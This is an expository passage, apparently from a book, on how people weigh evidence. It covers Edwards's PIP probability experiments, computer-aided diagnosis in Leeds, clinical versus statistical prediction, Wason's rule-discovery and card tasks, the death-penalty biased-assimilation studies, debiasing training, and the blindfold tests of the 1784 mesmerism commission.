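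Seventy-five male students answered an advertisement. The team chose the 36 who did best in an exam on this imaginary world, and 34 of them finished. Eight worked as PIP operators and gave likelihood ratios. Ten gave the odds on each war, revising them after every item, and six gave probabilities. The other ten named a fair price for insurance against each war, a task meant to resemble the way commanders reached a view at the time. The last three groups had to combine the evidence themselves.

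The four groups largely agreed about which way the evidence pointed, but the PIP group's odds moved much further. The table compares the other groups' final odds with the PIP group's, using lines that Edwards fitted to the results.

| What people estimated | When PIP gave 99 to 1 for war | When PIP gave even odds | When PIP gave 99 to 1 for peace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Odds | 4.0 to 1 for war | 1.7 to 1 for peace | 11.9 to 1 for peace |
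| Probabilities | 4.6 to 1 for war | 1.3 to 1 for peace | 7.7 to 1 for peace |
| Insurance prices | 1.9 to 1 for war | 1.9 to 1 for peace | 6.6 to 1 for peace |

The designers had hoped for an improvement of 10 or 20 per cent, but by their measure PIP was more than twice as efficient as its nearest competitor. The figures for odds of 99 to 1 on war are the least certain, because the plotted results reach only about 10 to 1 and the rest were extrapolated.

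Multiplication by computer cannot fully explain the difference. People in the odds group did not have to multiply either, because they moved levers along a logarithmic scale and left them in place between items. They only had to move each lever the right distance, but they changed the odds less than PIP operators did. Out of 5,400 judgements each, PIP operators on average gave 105 that at least doubled or halved the odds, while people in the odds group gave 16. It seems to have mattered that PIP operators considered each item without thinking about the total.

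A second experiment supports this. Eleven of the same students all gave likelihood ratios, but six could see the system's current odds as they worked. On the logarithmic scale, the final odds of those six varied about two thirds as much as those of the other five. Edwards suspected that the six were choosing ratios to produce the odds they wanted.

### No right answer to check against

Larger changes of opinion are better only if the evidence justifies them. Nobody could say what the correct odds of war were in an invented 1975, so the experiment could show that PIP was less cautious than its competitors but not that it was more accurate. The PIP group also leaned towards peace, reaching odds of about 12 to 1 in its favour on evidence that left the odds group at the starting figure of 5 to 1. Edwards acknowledged that nobody could tell which group was biased.

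Deciding in advance which hypothesis is true does not fully solve the problem, because the evidence can mislead. Suppose the bag is the mostly red one, but the first six chips are five blue and one red. One person puts the probability of the red bag at 45 per cent and another at 5. Bayes' rule gives 3 per cent, so the second person has made better use of the evidence, even though the first is closer to the truth.

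Lawrence Phillips found a task whose answers could be calculated. Six editors of the Michigan student newspaper judged how often pairs of letters began or ended the words in their own editorials. A computer had counted the pairs, and "th", for example, began words about 12 times as often as it ended them. Phillips then described two imaginary bags, one holding the pairs that began words and one holding those that ended them. The editors saw ten pairs drawn from one bag and had to work out which one.

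The odds the editors stated themselves were extremely conservative, typically about a twentieth of the correct odds for the bag of beginnings and less than a thousandth for the bag of endings. Phillips also asked them for a likelihood ratio for each pair and multiplied these together using Bayes' rule, as PIP would. The resulting odds were less conservative but not reliably right. One set of estimates favoured the wrong bag, and another gave odds more extreme than the correct ones.

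The multiplication had magnified a bias in the estimates. All the editors tended to overestimate how often letter pairs began words. In the second round, one editor's ratios were too high by a factor of about 1.3, which is a small error for a single pair but multiplies the odds by about 16 over ten pairs. After Phillips removed this bias, the calculated odds fell between the correct ones and those the editors had stated. But he needed the true frequencies to do this, and a warning centre would not have them.

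Multiplication also assumes that the items are independent once the hypothesis is given. If two newspapers print the same agency report and an expert gives each story a likelihood ratio of 3, the computer multiplies the odds by 9 when it should multiply them by 3. Two facts can also be stronger evidence together than separately. Edwards's example is a left-handed murder suspect and a blow struck from behind and to the left. An expert can allow for such connections only by judging each item in the light of the earlier ones, which brings back some of the mental work that PIP was meant to remove. The war scenarios avoided the problem because their items were made as unrelated as possible. Edwards accepted that this may have favoured PIP, and expected a smaller advantage with stories that unfolded over time.

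Tests by other researchers gave mixed results. In *A Study in Probabilistic Information Processing (PIP)*, Kaplan and Newman (1963) had 18 students work out from the sites of simulated bomb blasts whether an enemy was aiming at military, industrial or civilian targets. PIP gave the correct answer a higher probability, and did so sooner. Kaplan and Newman then ran a more complicated version with Sarah Lichtenstein, in which PIP did slightly worse than unaided judgement, apparently because the participants used a simpler model of the bombing than the experimenters had intended.

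### Abdominal pain in Leeds

Some of these difficulties are avoidable in medicine, because doctors usually find out eventually what was wrong with a patient, and the same diseases recur often enough for cases to be counted. In Leeds, the surgeon Tim de Dombal and colleagues built a program to diagnose sudden abdominal pain, which can come from appendicitis, a perforated ulcer or something that needs no operation. Doctors entered each patient's symptoms from a standard form. The program took the probability of each symptom in each disease from earlier patients' records and combined these probabilities using Bayes' rule.

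*Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain* (de Dombal, Leaper and colleagues, 1972) compared the program with the hospital's doctors on 304 patients. The program diagnosed 91.8 per cent of cases correctly, while the most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 79.6 per cent. The program wrongly treated symptoms as independent, but it could still rank the diseases correctly when its probabilities were too extreme.

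In a separate study that year, the Leeds group replaced the counted frequencies with doctors' estimates, and the program lost much of its advantage. This is a problem for Edwards's proposal, which depends on such estimates. Edwards had agreed that counts are better where they exist, but thought military systems would seldom have them.

The Leeds trial had covered 552 patients by the time it closed in August 1972, and the doctors had improved too. The share of inflamed appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36 to 4 per cent during the trial and rose back towards its old level afterwards. The doctors may have benefited from the program's advice, from filling in a thorough form for every patient, or from knowing that someone was checking their diagnoses.

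A much larger study, *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986), followed 16,737 patients and more than 250 doctors at eight centres. The doctors' initial diagnoses were right in 45.6 per cent of cases before the program arrived and in 65.3 per cent while it was in use. The share of appendices that burst fell by about half. But the study compared two periods and did not assign patients to the program at random, so it could not separate the effect of the calculations from that of the other changes that came with them. The US Navy adapted the program for submarines, which have no surgeon on board, but few hospitals used it routinely.

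### Statistical rules and clinical judgement

Psychologists were already arguing about whether formulas could match experts before Edwards made his proposal. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl, an American clinical psychologist, asked how best to combine information about a person to predict, for example, whether a prisoner will reoffend. A clinician can weigh the information mentally, or a clerk can apply a fixed rule derived from past cases. Meehl found 20 studies that compared the two methods, and the rule did at least as well as the clinician in all but one.

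Many of the rules in these studies simply added up points, with weights chosen to fit earlier outcomes, rather than applying Bayes' rule. Like PIP, they combined the evidence by calculation instead of intuition. Jack Sawyer, who reviewed 40 such comparisons in the 1960s, separated collecting information from combining it. Mechanical combination generally did better, but Sawyer thought that clinicians might still be valuable for observing things about a patient that no questionnaire records, which is much the same role that people have in PIP.

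William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). Mechanical methods were about 10 per cent more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and substantially worse in 6 to 16 per cent. There was little difference in many of the rest, so a hospital that adopts a rule may not gain much accuracy. It can reasonably expect to lose none, though, and a rule usually costs less than an expert's time. The advantage held for both experienced and inexperienced clinicians.

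This is stronger evidence for formulas than anything from the war room, because the studies checked predictions against real outcomes. It applies only where there are records of similar cases to build a rule from. For a unique event, such as a particular war, Edwards's system still depends on people's likelihood ratios, and there is little evidence that these are good enough.

### Conservative and neglectful at once

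The poker-chip experiments seem to contradict the experiments on base-rate neglect. People with chips cling too closely to the prior odds, while people judging engineers and lawyers almost ignore them. Both errors fit into one formula:

posterior odds = (prior odds)^a × (likelihood ratio)^b.

This is Bayes' rule when a and b both equal 1. If b is below 1, people give the evidence too little weight, which is conservatism. If a is below 1, they give the base rate too little weight. The same person can do both.

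Suppose someone has a = b = 0.5, and so takes the square root of both the prior odds and the likelihood ratio. In the problem with eight red chips and four blue, the prior odds are even, so their square root is still 1. The likelihood ratio falls from 29.6 to 5.4, which gives an answer of 84 per cent when it should be 97. For the mammogram, the prior odds go from 1 to 99 to about 1 to 10, and the likelihood ratio falls from 8.3 to 2.9, which gives 22 per cent when it should be 7.8. The same habit makes the probability too low in the first problem and too high in the second.

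The two groups of psychologists could easily miss each other's error. Most of the bag experiments used even prior odds, so the value of a made no difference, because 1 raised to any power is 1. In the engineer and lawyer experiment, the likelihood ratio cancels out of the comparison between the two groups of subjects, and b cancels with it, so the comparison gives an estimate of a. The subjects' average answers of 50 and 55 per cent correspond to odds that differ by a factor of 1.22, when they should differ by 5.44. Since 5.44^0.12 is about 1.22, a was roughly 0.12.

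The economist Daniel Benjamin reviewed decades of these experiments in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (2019) and estimated both exponents from the pooled results. On average, both were below 1.

The formula describes the errors without explaining them. Its exponents change with the problem, so they are not fixed traits of a person. For the 55:45 bags, b was above 1. In the engineer and lawyer experiment, a was 1 when people had no sketch to read and effectively zero when they had a sketch that contained no useful information.

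## The number-rule task and the death-penalty study: confirmation bias

In 1620 the English philosopher Francis Bacon described confirmation bias in the *Novum Organum*, a book on how to study nature. Bacon wrote that once people have adopted an opinion, they draw everything else in to support it, and they ignore or explain away counterexamples even when these outnumber the supporting cases. He retells a story about a man in a temple whose hosts showed him pictures of people who had survived shipwrecks after making vows to the gods. The man asked where the pictures were of those who had made vows and drowned.

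Psychologists have studied how people search for evidence mostly with puzzles, and how they judge it mostly with reports on political questions.

### Wason's number rule

Peter Wason, a psychologist at University College London, designed a puzzle in which anyone who collects only examples that support their guess will almost certainly go wrong. For *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960), he told 29 psychology students, one at a time, that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a simple rule. To discover it, they wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each set fit. They were to announce a rule only when highly confident, and they carried on if it was wrong.

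The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. A first-year student aged 19 took 17 minutes to find it.

| Sets she tried | Rule she then announced | Correct? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8, 10, 12; 14, 16, 18; 20, 22, 24; 1, 3, 5 | Start with any number and add two each time | No |
| 2, 6, 10; 1, 50, 99 | The middle number is the average of the other two | No |
| 3, 10, 17; 0, 3, 6 | Neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount | No |
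| 12, 8, 4 | Add the same number each time | No |
| 1, 4, 9 | Any three numbers in order of magnitude | Yes |

Every set fit the true rule except 12, 8, 4. Before each of her first three announcements, she had tried only examples of the rule she was about to announce, so she could not have discovered that it was too narrow. By contrast, a third-year student who was right first time, in nine minutes, tried a few sets of evenly spaced even numbers and then 6, 4, 2, which did not fit. She then gave up one regularity after another, trying 2, 6, 8, which has unequal steps, and 1, 17, 23, which has no even numbers.

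Six of the 29 students were right at their first announcement. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced a rule. Wason counted the sets that conflicted with a reason the student had already given and the sets that agreed with all the reasons given so far. The average ratio of conflicting to agreeing sets was 1.79 among the six who succeeded at once and 0.24 among the 22 who began with a wrong rule. Fifteen of those 22 had tried no conflicting sets. The 22 also stopped sooner, after fewer than four sets on average, compared with eight for the successful students.

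Learning that they were wrong helped many students. Of the 13 who made one wrong announcement, ten got the rule at their next attempt. But in 16 of 31 cases, the first set of numbers a student tried after a wrong announcement still fit the rule Wason had just rejected. Three students announced the same rule again in different words. Wason compared this to magic, where a believer can always blame a failed spell on a mistake in the wording.

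Later experimenters have found a similar success rate, about 20 per cent at the first attempt, and researchers have recently given the task to language models. Early critics objected that 2, 4, 6 misleads people because it suggests a much more specific rule than increasing numbers. Wason replied that the point was how people behaved once their hypothesis had received support, not whether they found the rule (Evans and Johnson-Laird, 2003, *Peter Wason (1924–2003)*). In a later study, he asked students who had announced a wrong rule how they could find out if they were wrong. Most said they would try more examples that fit their rule.

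### When a positive test can refute a hypothesis

In a positive test, people check a case for which their hypothesis predicts "yes", such as an example of their own rule. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that psychologists had confused positive testing with avoiding refutation. A positive test can refute a hypothesis, depending on how the hypothesis relates to the true rule.

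Two circles can represent the student's hypothesis and the true rule, each enclosing every set of numbers that fits. A positive test uses a set from inside the hypothesis circle and refutes the hypothesis if that set lies outside the rule circle. A negative test uses a set from outside the hypothesis circle and refutes the hypothesis if that set lies inside the rule circle. The table shows the possible results for the hypothesis "numbers increasing by two".

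| Position of the circles | Example of a true rule | Can a positive test refute? | Can a negative test refute? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hypothesis inside truth | Increasing numbers | No | Yes: 2, 4, 7 fits |
| Partly overlapping | Three even numbers | Yes: 1, 3, 5 does not fit | Yes: 4, 6, 2 fits |
| Truth inside hypothesis | Consecutive even numbers | Yes: 1, 3, 5 does not fit | No |
| Separate | Decreasing numbers | Yes: no example fits | Yes: 6, 4, 2 fits |
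| Identical | Numbers increasing by two | No | No |

In Wason's task, the circles for the hypothesis and the true rule cannot be separate, because 2, 4, 6 fits both. Wason chose a rule so broad that most people's hypotheses fall entirely within it. This is the only arrangement in which positive tests can never show that a wrong hypothesis is wrong. Outside the laboratory, people seldom know how their hypothesis relates to the true rule.

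But they may know roughly how common the thing they are predicting is, and this base rate affects which test is better. Suppose 10 people in 1,000 have a disease, and a doctor's hypothesis about risk factors also picks out 10 people, of whom 4 have it. The hypothesis wrongly includes 6 people and misses 6. The doctor has a 6 in 10 chance of finding a mistake by examining someone the hypothesis picks out, but only a 6 in 990 chance, or about 0.6 per cent, by examining one of the other 990.

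The positive test is 99 times as likely to refute the hypothesis. In general, if p is the base rate and the hypothesis picks out the right number of cases,

chance that a positive test refutes / chance that a negative test refutes = (1 − p)/p.

This ratio is above 1 whenever the base rate is below one half. Klayman and Ha think most real hypotheses concern uncommon things, such as schizophrenia or stars with planets, so they regard positive testing as a good general strategy. The choice of test also depends on which mistake is worse. An employer who mainly wants to avoid bad hires should check how the people hired turn out, which is a positive test of the hiring rule. Someone screening for a dangerous infection should worry more about missed cases, and so re-examine people who tested negative.

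The calculation fails when the hypothesis is much too narrow, as it was for Wason's students. About one in six sets drawn from a large range of numbers is in increasing order, but only a tiny share increase by exactly two. Klayman and Ha have a good defence of the students' choice of tests, but the students' confidence is harder to defend, since most had tried only three or four sets, all of one kind.

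### Four cards

A similar argument arose over another of Wason's puzzles. Four cards show A, D, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People have to say which cards they must turn over to find out whether the four cards obey a rule, which is that every vowel is paired with an even number. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. Nearly everyone picks A, and many add 4, which cannot break the rule whatever is on the back. Few pick 7. People do better with some familiar subjects. When the rule was "Every time I go to Manchester I travel by train", most people correctly chose the cards marked Manchester and Car.

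Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater (1994), in *A rational analysis of the selection task as optimal data selection*, argued that the usual choices make sense for someone who treats the cards as a sample from a larger population. Such a person wants to know whether vowels and even numbers go together at all, and should turn over the cards likely to reduce their uncertainty most. Oaksford and Chater measured uncertainty in bits, following Claude Shannon's theory of communication. A person who thinks two possibilities are equally likely has one bit of uncertainty.

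Suppose 10 per cent of cards have vowels and 20 per cent have even numbers (both figures are invented), and the person gives equal odds to the rule holding and to letters and numbers being unrelated. The table shows how much turning over each card reduces the person's uncertainty on average, and how often people chose that card in the experiments that Oaksford and Chater pooled.

| Card | Expected information | People who chose it |
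| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.61 bits | 89% |
| 4 | 0.15 bits | 62% |
| 7 | 0.05 bits | 25% |
| D | 0.01 bits | 16% |

If the rule holds, half of the cards with even numbers have vowels. If letters and numbers are unrelated, only a tenth do. A vowel on the back of the 4 therefore multiplies the odds that the rule is true by five. A vowel on the back of the 7 would disprove the rule, but even if the rule were false, the 7 would have a consonant on its back nine times out of ten.

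The order in which people choose the cards fits the analysis well. But Wason's instructions limited the rule to the four cards on the table, so turning over the 4 does not help test it. Even numbers are also not rare. The analysis therefore explains the choices only if people apply a habit suited to a world in which most properties are uncommon and most rules cover more than four things.

### The death-penalty study

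The students who did these puzzles had no stake in the answer and could not dispute the experimenter's yes or no, but people who read research on political questions care about the conclusion and can find fault with the study. In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) examined how people with firm opinions read such research. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about the death penalty and selected 48 with strong, consistent views, half in favour and half against.

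Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding the opposite. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The experimenters varied which method went with which finding, so that neither side's evidence had the better method overall. For each study, students read the result on a card and reported any change in their views. They then read the details, some criticisms and the researchers' reply, rated the study from −8 to 8, and again reported any change in their views. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) reproduces the average ratings.

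| | Supporters of the death penalty | Opponents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How well done: study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| How well done: study finding the opposite | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing: study finding the opposite | −1.8 | 0.1 |

Each side thought the study that supported its view was better done and more convincing. After reading both studies, supporters reported that they had become 1.5 points more in favour of the death penalty, and opponents reported that they had become 1.7 points more against it. Lord and colleagues concluded that the same mixed evidence had moved the two sides further apart, which they called polarisation.

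Much of the difference came from reading the details of the studies. Immediately after seeing a result card, both sides reported moving in the direction of the result. Opponents reported that a study finding deterrence had left them more opposed, by 0.9 points, only after they read the methods and criticisms. In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Kari Edwards and Edward Smith (1996) found that people spent longer on arguments against their beliefs, worked harder to refute them, and then judged them weaker. This process could produce the shift seen in opponents.

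Rating a surprising study lower is sometimes reasonable. Someone who reads 40°C on a thermometer in a snowy garden should suspect the thermometer. Lord and colleagues accepted this. They thought the students' mistake was to treat the remaining evidence as new support for an opinion they had already used to discount one study. Hiding a study's result from the people who rate its methods would keep their opinions from affecting the ratings, much as blinding does in medical trials.

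### Did the two sides really move apart?

The students in 1979 reported how much they thought their views had changed. Most later researchers have instead asked for people's views before and after reading and calculated the difference. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found polarisation in reported change on the death penalty, but according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared views before and after has found it. However, Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that some people do move from a moderate to a more extreme position after reading mixed evidence, though not often. They distinguish these people from those who start out neutral and form an opinion.

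Guess and Coppock also repeated the original procedure with 118 people online. The ratings showed the same bias as in 1979. Supporters reported moving 2.6 points towards the death penalty and opponents 3.1 points away from it, larger shifts than the Stanford students had reported. The direct measure did not show the same pattern. People seem to be poor judges of how their own opinions have changed, and some may have reported their position instead of their change.

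The original study had another weakness: everyone read the same mixture of evidence, so it couldn't show how changing the evidence affects opinions. Guess and Coppock therefore randomly assigned 686 people, including those 118, to six combinations of studies, ranging from two against deterrence to two in favour. They estimate that reading two studies in favour rather than two against raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale, among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Opinions of the death penalty itself moved less, by about 0.7 points for supporters and 0.2 for opponents, but also in the direction of the evidence. In two more experiments, they gave people evidence on gun control and arguments about the minimum wage. Of the 24 effects they estimated across the three experiments, 23 were in the direction the information supported.

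These are averages, so a few individuals may still have moved the wrong way. The participants also read calm summaries alone at a computer rather than arguing with an opponent, and they could not choose what to read. The lack of choice may matter less than it seems, since the evidence for selective attention and exposure is much more mixed than many people believe, according to Taber and Lodge (2006) in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*.

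People judge unwelcome evidence harshly, but their beliefs usually still move a little towards it. These findings are compatible because, as Gerber and Green recognised in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias* (1999), someone can think a study is poor and still give it some weight.

### Bayes' rule and diverging opinions

People whose opinions move apart may still be following Bayes' rule. If two people consider only whether the death penalty deters murder, and agree on how probable a report is under each answer, they must revise their odds in the same direction. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that the odds can move in opposite directions when a third factor affects the evidence.

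Suppose a report concludes that the death penalty does not deter crime. Anna and Ben agree that honest researchers would publish such a report with probability 0.2 if the penalty deters crime and 0.8 if it does not. They also agree that campaigners against the penalty would publish one with probability 0.6 if the penalty deters crime and 0.3 if it does not, because campaigners have more reason to publish when they have awkward facts to counter. Anna is sure that the report came from honest researchers, and Ben is sure that it came from campaigners.

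Anna starts with odds of 1 to 2 on deterrence. Her likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.8, or 1/4, so her odds become 1 to 8 and her probability falls from 33 to 11 per cent. Ben starts with odds of 2 to 1. His likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.3, or 2, so his odds become 4 to 1 and his probability rises from 67 to 80 per cent. They have read the same report and made no arithmetic mistakes, yet their probabilities are further apart than before. In simulations for an earlier paper, *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, Jern, Chang and Kemp found that such divergence was fairly common among the models they considered.

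A person can follow Bayes' rule and still be unreasonable, because the rule can be applied to any background beliefs. Coppock gives the example of a conspiracy theorist who treats film of a moon rocket taking off as further evidence of a hoax, reasoning that NASA would broadcast exactly that. Ben's belief about researchers could be just as baseless.

Some polarisation, however, is irrational under the standard theory. Under Bayes' rule, a person's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have later. Someone who is 60 per cent sure of a claim, but expects to be 70 per cent sure on average after a year of reading the news, should be 70 per cent sure now. Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, points out that people's opinions often drift in directions they could have predicted, and that differences in background beliefs do not reconcile this drift with Bayes'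 rule. Dorst still thinks that such drift can be rational, but has to give up part of the standard theory to defend that view.

Psychologists who study party politics have had the same dispute. Jonathan Baron and John Jost argued that many experiments on partisan bias measure rational Bayesian updating. Ditto, Chen and colleagues (2019), whose meta-analysis had found similar levels of bias among American liberals and conservatives, rejected this argument. The dispute is hard to settle from ratings of evidence alone, because a person may have good or bad reasons for distrusting a study.

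### Looking for the opposite

The obvious remedy for relying too much on positive tests is to tell people to try to prove themselves wrong. The philosopher Karl Popper had made falsifiability famous as a way to distinguish scientific hypotheses from unscientific ones, and Michael Gorman and colleagues turned it into an instruction for reasoners. In a game where players had to work out a rule about playing cards, the researchers told some of them to test their guesses by playing cards they expected to be wrong. According to the review in *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025), this helped in the card game but not in the standard 2-4-6 task.

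A remark by Wason suggests why. A student who believes the rule is "increasing by two" and tries 6, 4, 2 expects the answer no and gets it, so the hypothesis survives. To refute it, the student needs a set that breaks the hypothesis but fits the true rule, such as 2, 4, 7. Telling the student to be wrong doesn't show them how to find such a set.

Ryan Tweney and colleagues had more success in 1980 by changing the description of the task. They told people that every set of three numbers was either DAX or MED, and asked for the rule for each. DAX was increasing numbers and MED was everything else. Many more people solved it, although they made even fewer negative tests than usual. They treated the two classes as two hypotheses and tried examples of each, and a positive test of an idea about MED is also a negative test of the matching idea about DAX. Success also depended on the example of MED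 that people were given. In experiments by Maggie Gale and Linden Ball, about 75 per cent of people succeeded when the example was 6, 4, 2, about 34 per cent when it was 9, 8, 1, and about 20 per cent when it was 4, 4, 4.

Branchini and colleagues tried to get people to find the contrast for themselves. They randomly assigned 180 people to three groups of 60 and allowed everyone three announcements. One group learned to list the properties of 2, 4, 6, write down the opposite of each and use the opposites to make new sets. Someone who wrote "increasing", for example, would try a decreasing set. In this group, 78 per cent found the rule. The second group only listed the properties, and 38 per cent succeeded, about the same as the 37 per cent in the third group, which had no training.

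The people who used opposites succeeded although they tried fewer sets before each announcement than the untrained group. They were more likely to try a decreasing set, and did so earlier. The rule was about order, and "increasing" has an obvious opposite, so using opposites led them directly to the feature that mattered. The method might help less with a rule such as "the numbers add up to less than 100".

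A similar idea can reduce bias in how people read evidence. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) credited Bacon with first noticing that people fail to consider possibilities at odds with their beliefs. They repeated the death-penalty study with two new sets of instructions. Some students were told to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Others were told to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The first instruction did little to reduce the bias, but the second largely removed it. In a second experiment, the same strategy also made people less one-sided in choosing questions to learn about someone's personality.

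People usually give the instruction that failed, but someone who already believes they are judging fairly sees nothing to change when told to be fair. Asking about the opposite result gives them a specific comparison to make.

### Reasons for doubt and overconfidence

Considering reasons why one's answer might be wrong also reduces overconfidence, the tendency to be surer of one's answers than their accuracy warrants. When well-calibrated people are 80 per cent confident in their answers, they are right 80 per cent of the time. In typical experiments with general-knowledge questions, people who report that level of confidence are right well below 80 per cent of the time.

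In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff suspected that people choose an answer and then think mainly of reasons why it is right. They gave people questions with two possible answers. When people had to list reasons for and against both answers before choosing, their confidence matched their accuracy much better. In a second experiment, people chose first and then wrote down one reason for their choice, one reason against it, or one of each. Writing a reason against the choice improved the match somewhat. Writing a reason for it made no difference, as one would expect if people had already thought of it.

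The method has some effect on experts too. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just heard. They gave car experts a suggested value for a used car and found that this value had less influence on those who listed arguments against it.

### Training and whether it transfers

All these methods need someone to prompt the thinker at the right moment. Training is meant to make the prompt unnecessary, and the American intelligence research agency IARPA has paid for two large tests of such training.

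In *Debiasing Decisions*, Carey Morewedge and colleagues (2015) tested whether computer games and instructional videos could reduce bias. Players made judgements in a detective story, learned after each part how biased they had been, and practised again. The first experiment covered confirmation bias and two other errors, and the second covered three more, including anchoring. Immediately after training, the games had reduced overall bias scores by at least 32 per cent and the videos by at least 19 per cent. Two to three months later, the reductions were still at least 24 and 19 per cent. The effects of a single session therefore lasted, but they were measured with questionnaires about the same biases that the training had explained.

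In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2014) tested whether training improved forecasts of real events. Over two years, more than 2,000 volunteers gave probabilities for questions such as whether a head of government would leave office by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to a short course in probability, which taught them to start from base rates, average several estimates and watch for common biases, including the tendency to seek confirmation. Trained forecasters were more accurate than untrained ones. Welton Chang and colleagues later analysed four years of the tournament and found that training of less than an hour improved accuracy scores by 6 to 11 per cent in each year. The course taught several skills together, so the results do not show how much of the gain came from resisting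 confirmation bias.

It is less clear whether people use such training in situations that do not resemble it. A 2021 review by Hans Korteling and colleagues found only about a dozen adequate studies of whether training against bias lasts or transfers, and almost all tested whether it lasts. The best evidence on transfer comes from *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019), by Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge. They had 290 graduate students play the game that covers confirmation bias. In their ordinary courses, the students also decided whether a racing team with a history of engine failures should enter its next race. The case, modelled on the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, described the failures but left out the races without them. Only the full record showed how dangerous cold weather was.

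Students who played the game before studying the case were 29 per cent less likely to choose to race than those who played it afterwards. Nobody had told them that the game and the case were connected. But the course timetable, rather than random assignment, determined who played first, and the racing decision was a single classroom exercise with nothing at stake.

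## From the mesmerism inquiry of 1784 to the streptomycin trial: blinding and randomisation

Training against bias teaches people to judge fairly even when they know which result they expect. Blinding instead keeps the subjects of an experiment, or the people who assess them, from knowing who received which treatment. Randomisation assigns treatments by chance, for example with shuffled cards, so that nobody chooses who gets what. Medical trials now often combine the two methods, but they have separate histories. A royal commission in Paris used blindfolds in 1784 to test whether mesmerism, a fashionable cure, had any physical basis, and the main argument for randomisation came from farm experiments in the 1920s.

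### Blindfolds in Franklin's house

Franz Mesmer, a physician who moved from Vienna to Paris in 1778, taught that an invisible fluid called animal magnetism flows through all living bodies and that disturbances in its flow cause every illness. Patients sat around an oak tub and held iron rods that supposedly carried the fluid, while a piano played. Some felt nothing, but others coughed, sweated or fell into convulsions, known as crises, which could last three hours.

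Louis XVI appointed a commission to investigate mesmerism, whose members included Benjamin Franklin and the chemist Antoine Lavoisier. Donaldson (2014) translates its report in *Royal Commission on Animal Magnetism*. Mesmer would not let anyone examine his methods, so the commissioners studied his follower Charles Deslon, who wanted them to judge the treatment by its cures. They refused, because many patients recover without treatment, and looked at immediate effects instead. Of the first 14 patients they watched, five seemed to feel something. The three clearest cases were all poor, and the commissioners suspected that paid patients might hope to please by feeling an effect.

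For the experiments, Lavoisier planned to magnetise some people without their knowledge and to persuade others that they were being magnetised when they were not. He wrote that any other design would obscure the question. After the first few tests, the commissioners used a blindfold made of two rubber cups filled with eiderdown, which shut out even daylight.

One of the first people they blindfolded, before they had this device, worked as a porter for a Paris doctor. With her eyes open, she had felt heat wherever the magnetiser pointed, including something like a flame moving over her face. Blindfolded and magnetised on the stomach and back, she felt heat in her head and pain in her eyes and left ear. The magnetiser then let her think he was at work while he did nothing, and she reported the same sensations, with heat in her back as well. After a quarter of an hour he silently began to magnetise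 her stomach. She felt nothing there, and the heat in her back went away.

In Franklin's garden at Passy, Deslon magnetised an apricot tree and provided a 12-year-old boy he considered sensitive to the fluid. The commissioners led the boy, blindfolded, to four other trees. He sweated and coughed at the first and felt dazed at the second. At the third he said he was getting close to the magnetised tree, which was 38 feet away. At the fourth, 48 feet away, he lost consciousness and his limbs went stiff. Deslon suggested that all trees are naturally magnetised. The commissioners replied that, if so, no sensitive person could safely walk in a garden. Another of Deslon's patients had a crisis when handed the fourth cup in a series, which was an ordinary one, and then drank calmly from the magnetised cup.

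The most complete test involved a linen worker whom the report calls Mlle de B. The commissioners observed her in three conditions.

| | She believed someone was magnetising her | She did not know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone was magnetising her | Full crisis within 12 minutes | No effect in 30 minutes |
| Nobody was magnetising her | Full crisis within 3 minutes | Not tested |

She had the three-minute crisis in front of a closed door, after the commissioners told her that Deslon was behind it. On a later day she chatted cheerfully beside a paper screen while a doctor magnetised her through it from a foot and a half away. To check whether she was just less sensitive that day, the doctor then came round the screen and magnetised her openly. He deliberately broke Mesmer's rules about magnetic poles, so by the theory nothing should have happened, but she had a crisis anyway.

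The commissioners concluded that imagination without magnetism produces convulsions and that "magnetism without imagination produces nothing". They tested few people, and the questioners knew what the answers should be and deliberately asked leading questions. This matters less than it would in most experiments, because a person who could feel the fluid should have contradicted a misleading question. Deslon had also chosen several of the subjects for their sensitivity.

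The tests showed that the fluid did not cause the crises, but not whether patients got better. Deslon more or less conceded the first point, saying that imagination probably played the largest part and that doctors should use it if it relieved suffering. The commissioners agreed that hope helps people recover, but they thought repeated convulsions were dangerous.

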